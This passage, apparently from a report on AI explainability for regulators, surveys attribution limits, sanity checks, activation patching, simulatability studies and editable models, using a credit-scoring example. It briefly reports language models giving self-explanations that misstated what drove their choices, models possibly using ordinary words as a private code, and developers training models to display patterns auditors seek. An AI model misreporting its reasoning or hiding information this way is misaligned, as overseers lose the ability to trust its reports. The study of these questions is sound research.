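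Suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower a person's score. Any method of deciding has one success rate when the true answer is "raise" and another when it is "lower". The main theorem proves that, for the least favourable models, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves with a rate of ½ for each answer.

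The proof works because the attributions depend partly on how the model treats baseline cases, which may be very different from the person being assessed. Bilodeau and colleagues can give income any attribution by changing the model's behaviour only for those distant cases. Income can therefore have the same attribution in two models, even though more income helps this person in one and hurts them in the other.

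The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of models can represent functions made of straight segments, as ordinary neural networks can. Boosted trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the credit model in the first section, although small trees can represent both the AND and the OR rule. The theorem also doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong about any particular model, and for a linear model SHAP gives the right direction.

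Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could be used to tell which way to change a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better on the five datasets in table form, which included credit approvals, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

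*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with correlated inputs. As a partial remedy, it proposes scoring groups of inputs, which can succeed where scoring single inputs fails.

Querying the model repeatedly is a more direct alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes to ten features affect a model's output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. That many runs is easy for a credit model, which can score thousands of applicants in seconds. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking every word in a long document this way is impossible in practice.

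### Randomising the model

The simplest check is whether an explanation depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to methods meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new highlights with the originals. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model to fit the shuffled labels. If the highlights stay much the same in either test, the method can't be showing what the original model learned.

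Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same highlights even when every weight was random. Their results looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original after much of the network had become random, but someone checking by eye could easily have missed the change because the outline of a bird was still visible.

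The test's result depends on the images as well as the explanation method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images built so that only one of several objects determined the right label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. An auditor should therefore run the test on a task close to the model's real one. Researchers still use the test on new models, for example on an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

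Passing this test doesn't prove much. SHAP should normally pass, because it calculates its scores from the model's outputs, but it still can't tell the AND lender from the OR lender. The test is useful mainly because a bad method can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this possibility of failure as a condition for any check. The paper examines systems in which one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. Accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that the description is right, because the two models could be using ordinary words as a private code.

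### Comparing explanation methods

Another check is to explain the same output with several methods. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

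The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They measured, among other things, whether two methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on the direction of their effect. On a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. The methods agreed more on data with fewer features. LIME and a version of SHAP also agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered.

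Practitioners had no good way to settle these disagreements. In a follow-up study, 14 people said they had encountered them in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the easiest method to use, and five had no clear approach. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations, many chose the one that matched their intuition. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

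Taking a majority vote among methods wouldn't solve the problem. For both the AND and OR lenders, Integrated Gradients gives each input ½, as SHAP does, if the rules are written as *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. The plain gradient, which measures the model's sensitivity at the applicant's own values, gives each input 1 under the AND rule and 0 under the OR rule. The vote would reject the gradient, even though it correctly shows what happens if the applicant loses the job. Methods often disagree because they measure different things, so the user has to decide which question matters before choosing a method.

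Measures of faithfulness can also disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several on tabular data, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each is a proxy with its own assumptions, so results can change with the task and the model. A requirement for faithfulness should therefore specify both the measure and the passing score.

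### Removing or swapping the supposed cause

If an explanation attributes an output to a particular input, changing that input should usually change the output. Researchers often test this by removing the inputs ranked most important and measuring how much the output changes, or by keeping only those inputs and measuring how close the output stays to the original.

Both tests can mislead when inputs interact. Under the OR rule, removing the steady job changes nothing because the clean record is enough, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the job was irrelevant. Removing both inputs shows that they mattered together. Deleting words or blanking out values can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change because the input is unusual. Swapping in a realistic value from another case reduces this risk.

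Researchers can make similar swaps inside a neural network, a technique known as activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see how far the output follows. Barez and colleagues give a common measure of the result:

recovery = (output after the swap − original output) / (output for the other input − original output)

Suppose a model gives one applicant a 20% chance of repaying and another an 80% chance. Researchers think certain components carry information about income, so they copy those components' activity from the second applicant's run into the first's. If the first applicant's chance rises to 65%, the recovery is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 75%. The measure becomes unreliable when the two original outputs are close, because the denominator is then near zero.

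Probes especially need to be tested with interventions, because a probe may accurately read an applicant's sex from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information in its decision. The probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present, and without an intervention we can't tell whether it affects the output.

### Repeating the analysis

Many explanation methods involve chance. LIME alters a case at random, and a sparse autoencoder starts its training from random numbers. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a tester can repeat the analysis on the same model with different seeds. If the main reason given for refusing an applicant changes from debt to length of employment, the reason stated in the applicant's notice depends partly on chance.

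An explanation that changes when the model itself is retrained with a new seed may still be faithful. Two equally accurate models may have learned different rules, in which case their explanations should differ. A stable explanation can also be false. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same highlights however much of the model Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

### A framework with five dimensions

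No single check is enough, so the survey by Barez and colleagues proposes judging mechanistic interpretability methods on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the tester wants to know | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the real effects of the components? | Correlation between scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
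| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Do the components cause this behaviour in particular? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

Checking that an explanation is causally valid takes three tests, including one for necessity and one for sufficiency. Suppose researchers think a model uses a circuit they have found to compare numbers, and the model normally gets 90% of comparisons right. When they switch the circuit off by replacing its activity with neutral values, accuracy falls to 36%. Necessity is the share of performance lost, 1 − 36/90, or 60%. When they keep the circuit and switch off everything else, accuracy is 72%. Sufficiency is the share of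 performance kept, 72/90, or 80%.

Specificity is the share of the total damage that falls on the ability the circuit is supposed to explain. If switching off the circuit lowers the score on comparisons by 54 points and the score on each of two unrelated tasks by 3 points, specificity is 54 / (54 + 3 + 3), or 90%. The researchers should also switch off random components of the same size. If that does just as much damage, they haven't found anything special about the circuit.

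Barez and colleagues want researchers to choose the behaviour and the criteria for success in advance, compare their method with simple alternatives, and report results on all five dimensions, including failures. This would make it harder to publish only the examples that worked. They acknowledge that a full evaluation takes substantial resources, that the pass marks may have little theoretical basis and that results can vary between tasks. An auditor of a credit model could still use most of the framework by applying it to input features instead of internal components.

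### The price of a complete explanation

If an explanation has to be much simpler than the model, even better methods can't remove every mismatch between them. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model's outputs. It measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that calculates the function. An explanation that is less complex than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's shortest program would also calculate the model's outputs, which is impossible because it is shorter than the model's shortest program.

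Rao concludes from this that regulators face a trilemma, in which they can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand and negligible explanation error all at once. But the proof only shows that a readable explanation must contain some error, not that the error must be more than negligible. It guarantees an error only as large as the smallest possible gap between two outputs, and this minimum doesn't grow with the model's complexity. For a credit score in whole points, the explanation might be wrong by one point for one applicant.

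Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

"Completely faithful" is a very strict condition here. A fixed program must be able to calculate from the explanation, to any desired precision, the probability of every output the AI might give. Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness, on the reasonable assumption that nobody can understand an extremely long explanation. Their inequality is:

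E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[*L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)] + *c*

E means the average over questions *X* and their right answers *Y*. The first term gets smaller as the AI gives more probability to the right answers. In the second term, |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation and *L* is the maximum number of bits per character, so the term is roughly the explanation's length in bits. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question, and *c* is a constant.

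Anyone with a completely faithful explanation could calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to compress the right answer into very few bits. The explanation and those bits together amount to a program that outputs the answer, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

The result matters less for credit scoring than for systems with long outputs. A program can contain the answer, so the shortest program is never much longer than the answer. For a yes or no, that length is close to zero, so the inequality sets no useful limit. If a chatbot's right answer needs 8,000 bits and the first term is 1,000 bits, the explanation needs about 7,000 bits, ignoring the small terms. That is 1,000 characters at 7 bits each, which is still easy to read. For an image that needs several million bits, the minimum length could be hundreds of thousands of characters. An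 explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the longest explanation needed for any single input.

Nobody can calculate these limits for a real system, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. Suzuki and Wang also leave open how short an explanation can be if it is only partly faithful, which is the case regulators mostly face.

### An error allowance for explanations

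Both theorems support asking for partial explanations and stating how much error is acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in 2020 that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because researchers could nearly always find some case in which a method failed.

Most of the duties in the previous section are compatible with partial explanations. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may make contradictory demands on complex models, but deployers can use a system appropriately without an explanation that reproduces every output. Regulation B requires only the principal reasons, which are themselves a partial explanation.

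Rao's more useful proposal is to specify, for each purpose, the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error, the form of the explanation and a limit on its complexity. The bank's policy in the worked example nearly does this, allowing an error of up to 2% for the stated changes.

But a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one group. If the sample of 1,000 includes 100 self-employed people and all 20 permitted failures are among them, one in five of them gets a false notice and the bank still passes. The policy should therefore also set a limit for each important group.

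The allowance also shouldn't excuse errors that are easy to prevent. The theorems concern explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour, whereas a counterfactual makes a single claim about it. The bank can check each refused applicant's counterfactual by running the model again before sending the notice, and correct any that are wrong. Nobody can check a validator's summary of the whole model against every possible applicant, so the summary needs a stated error rate and a description of the cases on which the bank measured it.

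Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warn in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that legal thresholds could turn explanation into a box-ticking exercise. An error allowance could have this effect if the bank reported only that the summary had passed. The validator also needs to see which applicants the summary gets wrong, because the model may be treating them in an unexpected way.

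## Predicting how a system will behave in new circumstances

The bank's validator wants to know how a credit model will score applicants in a recession. An explanation helps if it makes the validator's predictions more accurate. A tester can measure this directly by choosing inputs that the validator hasn't seen the model handle, asking the validator to predict the outputs with and without the explanation, and then running the model to check the predictions. Simulatability is how much the explanation improves their accuracy. The SHAP values for the AND and OR lenders would fail this test because they were identical.

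An explanation can pass the test even if the behaviour it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An auditor who knows this rule can predict when the model will refuse harmless requests and when it will accept dangerous ones.

### Simulatability gain

The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy:

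gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The same gain is harder to achieve when predictors make few mistakes to begin with. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% of the time with one. The normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% would also give 0.30. Zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative number means it made the predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy without the explanation is close to 100%, because a few lucky guesses can then change it a lot.

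### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Mayne and colleagues measured this gain for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven well-known datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted that model's answer to a question about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

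The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of questions. In most of the datasets, the two cases differed in at most two facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Both cases came from real records, which avoids the medically inconsistent patients that automatic edits produced in some earlier tests.

Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. With Gemini 3 Flash's explanations, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 82.4%, a normalised gain of 31%. But even with explanations, the predictors got 18% to 30% of the answers wrong, depending on the model.

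No explanation could have removed all of these errors, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 36%, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

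For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also continue straight if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men both times, which suggests that gender influenced the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

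The figure of 5% to 15% probably overstates how often explanations cause mistakes, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Results on a particular task can also be much worse than a high average suggests. The average normalised gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from one of Google's Gemma models made predictions considerably worse (−30%). A regulator should therefore ask for results on the task the system will perform.

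When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. This is reassuring for regulators concerned about discrimination, because the models seem to have struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts, not to have hidden a social bias. However, none of the models had an obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what happens when a model does.

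### Which kinds of explanation help most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on the same scale. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models could say so.

To find out which parts of a passage mattered, the researchers used a feature-attribution method that alters parts of the text and measures how the answer changes. They put the results into plain sentences, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The gains below are increases in the share of answers predicted exactly. They are not normalised, so they can't be compared with the 11% to 37% above.

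| What the predictor received | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most important sentence | 10 to 17 |
| The most important sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| A reason the model gave after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The attribution results, rewritten by a language model | About 2 |
| The most important words alone | −1 to 1 |

Single words barely helped the predictor, probably because they gave it too little context. Having a language model rewrite the attribution results as a smoother sentence helped much less than quoting the most important sentence. A company that polishes its explanations for readability could make them less useful for prediction without noticing.

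Chain of thought isn't always the most useful explanation for predicting a model's behavior. Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought, which were about five times as long. So a requirement shouldn't specify a format just because it worked well on another task.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the model

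A model's chain of thought can help a predictor either by showing how that particular model reasons or by working out the answer that any competent model would give. To separate these two effects, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers.

When GPT-5 mini read the chain of thought from Llama, a model made by Meta, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much, so most of the gain came from information about the task rather than about Llama. In one example, the chain of thought pointed out that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then had to predict the answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine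 was founded. The hint would have helped it predict any careful reader's answer.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outside models lack. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and the outside models' explanations gave 31.7%, almost nine-tenths as much.

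The source of the information may not matter to someone who only wants accurate forecasts. But knowledge of the task helps least in predicting mistakes that a competent person wouldn't expect, and a validator most needs to predict those mistakes.

This also creates a problem for tests that use language models as predictors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how smaller models would classify texts, for example by the profession of the person described. The smaller models had misclassified half of the test cases, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, the predictors scored over 70% without any explanation, knowing only the task and the category names, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the smaller models.

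Adding explanations changed few of the predictors' answers, even when the explanations were very different. One method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was *not* a dentist. On the set of professions that included dentists, the predictors averaged 71.2% with either method.

Researchers have tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 1". The predictor then has to work out what each label means, so an explanation can improve predictions just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues wrote "explanations" that did only this, and these beat every genuine method they tested. They recommend including more of the model's mistakes in the test and checking that a genuine explanation does better than one that only reveals the names.

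### Tests with people

People may benefit much less from a model's explanations of its answers than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a model from 2023) and a related question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the related question, then read its explanation of the original answer and predicted again.

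Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, this is 14 more correct answers and could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Some of this increase may have come from considering the question a second time. Such a rise in confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is still worrying, because a validator who feels sure of a forecast has less reason to test it.

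The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. If the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, they often had to guess. Some explanations also misled them with a plausible but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer used this comparison to predict what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

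On a similar test, the stronger of two language models improved by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker by about 30. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the models could abstain for lack of information, while the people had to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On this evidence, language models are a poor substitute for the people an explanation is meant to help.

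### Checking whether a known mechanism is still in use

Researchers can also forecast a model's behavior from its internal activity. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start with tasks for which they know at least part of the mechanism that produces correct answers. When the model receives an unfamiliar input, they check whether it still uses that mechanism and, if it does, predict that its answer will be correct.

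One task asks whether the price of an item falls between two limits. On familiar questions, the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, then combines the results. The researchers test a new question with a form of activation patching:

1. Using familiar questions that the model answers correctly, the researchers find the part of its internal activity that carries one of the intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
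2. They run the model on the new question and copy this part of its activity.
3. They insert the copy into the model's run on a familiar question and leave the rest of the activity unchanged.
4. They check whether the output is now what the copied result implies, and repeat this with several familiar questions. The more often it is, the more likely the answer to the new question is to be right.

Suppose the familiar question is whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10. The correct answer is no, because $3 is below the lower limit. The new question is whether a 6 lira item costs between 2 and 8 lira. If the model has handled the new question properly, the activity copied from it represents "above the lower limit". Inserting that activity while the model answers the $3 question should change the answer from no to yes, since $3 is already below the upper limit. If the answer stays the same,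 the model may not have made the comparison properly in lira.

Huang and colleagues tested this method on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The model had to compare prices, work out which person a sentence referred to, recall facts, answer multiple-choice exam questions and follow an instruction. The researchers made each task unfamiliar in two ways, such as adding typos, changing the language or inserting distracting text.

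They compared the method with probes and with confidence scores, which are based on the probability the model gives to its own output. The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would receive a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. These are the results for the price task:

| Method | Familiar questions | Changed currency format |
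|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last word of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Check on the known mechanism | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe performed best on familiar questions, so an auditor who chose a method by its results on familiar data would have picked it, but it lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. The check on the known mechanism was the most accurate method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was about 14% higher than earlier methods' scores.

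The method requires many extra runs of the model, and someone has to find the mechanism first. Partial knowledge of the mechanism can be enough, though. Nobody fully knows how a model answers exam questions on international law, but Huang and colleagues could still use the steps that a model follows for all multiple-choice questions. The method's advantage over confidence scores was smaller on the exam questions, and confidence scores did slightly better when those questions were familiar.

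### A pattern that predicts a rule without causing it

Huang and colleagues assume that the best evidence for predicting a model's answers is something that helps cause them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found useful evidence that did not help cause the answers. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets.

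Every training example fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()))", but only the counting rule accepts ")(", which has equal numbers in the wrong order. All the models learned to classify familiar strings almost perfectly, but their accuracy did not show which rule they would apply to strings where the two rules give different answers.

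Most models followed one rule or the other, but a few of the simplest judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They didn't do this with familiar strings, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed it.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention, which determines how much weight each part of the input gets, using only familiar strings. In some models, one component gave different weights to the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. Models with such a component usually followed the rule on unfamiliar strings too.

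The researchers next removed these patterns by forcing the models to give every position equal weight. If the patterns made the models follow the nesting rule, removing them should have made the models follow it less often. This happened with one type of pattern, but removing the most common type made the models follow the rule *more* often. The most common type was a good sign that a model had learned the rule, but it interfered with the model's use of it. In another experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would use, but removing it made almost no difference.

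### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

These findings are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared signals inside a single model and found that the ones it used to produce its answers were usually the most reliable. Li and colleagues compared many models and found a pattern that tended to accompany a certain rule. They liken this to the genetic link between red hair and people's tolerance of painkillers, where hair colour can help predict the response without causing it.

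So a forecast doesn't have to be based on a cause. But Li and colleagues found their pattern only because they had hundreds of similar models and could check how each one treated unfamiliar strings. A bank has one credit model and perhaps a few earlier versions, and may never have seen any of them operate in a recession. The pattern could also become unreliable if developers trained the next model differently. A developer who knew which pattern the auditor was looking for might train the model to show it.

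Causal evidence has the advantage that researchers can collect it from a single model, but it can also fail when circumstances change. When Li and colleagues forced the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial and only weakly correlated with those on familiar ones (0.24). Researchers who experiment only on familiar data could therefore conclude that a component hardly matters when it matters a great deal on unfamiliar data. Huang and colleagues also found some internal signals that strongly affected the output but poorly predicted whether it was correct, perhaps because the model computed them properly even when it went wrong later.

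An auditor should judge both patterns and causal accounts by how well they have predicted behaviour. A pattern that has correctly predicted the behaviour of many similar models deserves more trust than a detailed causal account that has never predicted anything. Changing the behaviour, however, requires knowing its cause. For example, an engineer who tried to reinforce the nesting rule in the bracket models by strengthening their most common attention pattern might well have weakened the rule.

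### Cheaper ways to make the same forecast

Explanations need to be compared with methods that take less computation, such as confidence scores. These scores require almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. They work fairly well for multiple-choice questions and recalled facts, but less well for open-ended answers, where the model can express the same answer in many ways. They also became less reliable in most of the unfamiliar settings that Huang and colleagues tested.

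Asking a model how confident it is may be much less useful. In Mayne and colleagues' study, models were right 57% of the time when they reported high confidence and 68% of the time when they reported low confidence, though they rarely reported low confidence, so the second figure is based on far fewer answers. Their explanations did help predictors more when the models reported high confidence, raising predictors' accuracy by 12 points, compared with only 4.5 points when they reported low confidence.

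A competition now compares these methods on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses systems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve difficult maths problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that has solved it and a type of change, such as new wording or added typos. They must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after such changes, and they can use the model's internal activity to do so.

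Small changes to how a problem is written can lower even a strong model's success rate. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after it was reworded. On another problem, typos reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these cases to show that large drops occur, so they can't be used to estimate how common such drops are.

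In the organisers' own trials on a small model, a simple probe predicted correctly 58% of the time and a method based on confidence scores 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trials were small, and the difference between the two methods may be due to chance. Even so, the 69% result gives entrants a baseline, since an elaborate internal analysis that can't beat it is hard to justify. A workshop on the competition is scheduled for 11 December 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page.

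Behavioural testing is the strongest alternative to explanations for predicting what a model will do. To score a simulatability test, the tester has to run the model on every new input, which reveals the output without an explanation. The bank's validator could do the same by running the credit model on invented applicants typical of a recession.

An explanation can help when there are too many possible inputs to test, as with long chatbot conversations, or when the forecaster can't run the model. It can also suggest inputs that nobody had thought to try. But explanations may help a validator less than the gains above suggest, because Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only one earlier answer, and a validator would normally have seen much more. In most of their comparisons, Poché and colleagues gave predictors examples of the model's past decisions, and explanations then added little.

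### From nearby cases to a recession

The new circumstances in all these experiments differ much less from the original ones than a recession would from years of growth. Mayne and colleagues mostly changed one or two facts about a person. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, they allowed up to five changes, and the explanations became less useful the further the new case was from the original. A recession could change an applicant's job, income, savings and debts at once.

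Huang and colleagues' changes were also small in that they didn't alter the rule for a correct answer. For example, six is between two and eight in any currency. A recession, however, can change which applicants are likely to repay. A credit model that treats ten years with the same employer as a sign of safety may go on doing so in a recession, even for people whose employers are about to close. A check on its internal mechanism would correctly show no change, but the scores would be wrong.

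The validator therefore has to forecast both what scores the model will give and whether those scores will still match how people repay. Test runs can usually settle the first. An explanation is more useful for the second, because it may show that the model relies heavily on length of employment. The validator then needs evidence from outside the model, such as loan repayment records for long-serving employees in earlier recessions.

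The bracket models were also a much easier case than most real systems. Li and colleagues designed the task themselves, so they knew in advance which two rules to look for and could write strings that distinguished them. Even then, some models unexpectedly judged strings by their first bracket. Nobody has a complete list of the rules that a large language model or a credit model with 500 inputs might have learned.

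A bank with records from an earlier downturn could run a more realistic test. It would train a version of the model only on data from before the downturn, and ask validators to predict which groups of borrowers that version would misjudge once the downturn began. All the validators would receive the model's past scores and the usual test results, and half would also receive an explanation of the model. The bank could then compare their predictions with what happened. The validators shouldn't know which downturn the records come from, or they might rely on their memory of it.

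If there are no such records, the bank can at least measure how quickly an explanation becomes less useful for prediction as more facts about an applicant change. Suppose the normalised gain is 0.30 when two facts change, 0.10 when five change and zero when eight change. The validators could use the explanation to predict how the model will treat slightly unusual applicants, but not how it will behave in a severe recession. For a recession, the bank would need protection that doesn't depend on a forecast, such as a limit on how much it lends on the model's recommendation alone.

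## Changing how a model behaves

A bank's engineer may be able to predict that a credit model will lower people's scores because of a quirk in their address, yet not know how to stop it. To fix the model, the engineer needs to find a part to alter, know roughly what altering it will do, and be confident that other applicants' scores will hardly change. The engineer can learn most of this by reading the model if it is simple enough, but with a large language model, researchers mostly have to make the change and measure the effects.

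### Models that people can edit by hand

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia records of the 1990s with a model that doctors could read and correct. It was a generalised additive model with extra terms for a few pairs of inputs:

*g*(risk) = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

*β*₀ is a constant. Each *fⱼ* turns one fact about the patient into points, and each *fᵢⱼ* does the same for a pair of facts. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, *g* is usually the logarithm of the odds. Doctors can view each *fⱼ* as a graph. In this model, patients under 50 get about −0.25 points for age and patients aged 85 or over get about 0.35. Ignoring the pair terms, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by *e*^0.6, or about 1.8.

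The model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk because the records reflected the intensive care that asthmatic patients had received. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair the model by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term removes exactly the points it contributed to each patient's score and doesn't change the other terms, so the expert can calculate the effect beforehand.

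The expert can't get the right value from the calculation. If the expert deletes the term, the model predicts the same risk for asthmatic patients as for otherwise similar ones, although their risk without hospital care is much higher, by an amount the records can't show. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, since the new model might relearn part of the pattern from related facts such as wheezing.

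The graphs also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, concludes that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The researchers missed these patterns because their rule-based model contained no such rules. People can therefore use a readable model to find likely faults in an opaque one trained on the same data, but they can't count on it to reveal all of them.

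The original team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else needed fixing.

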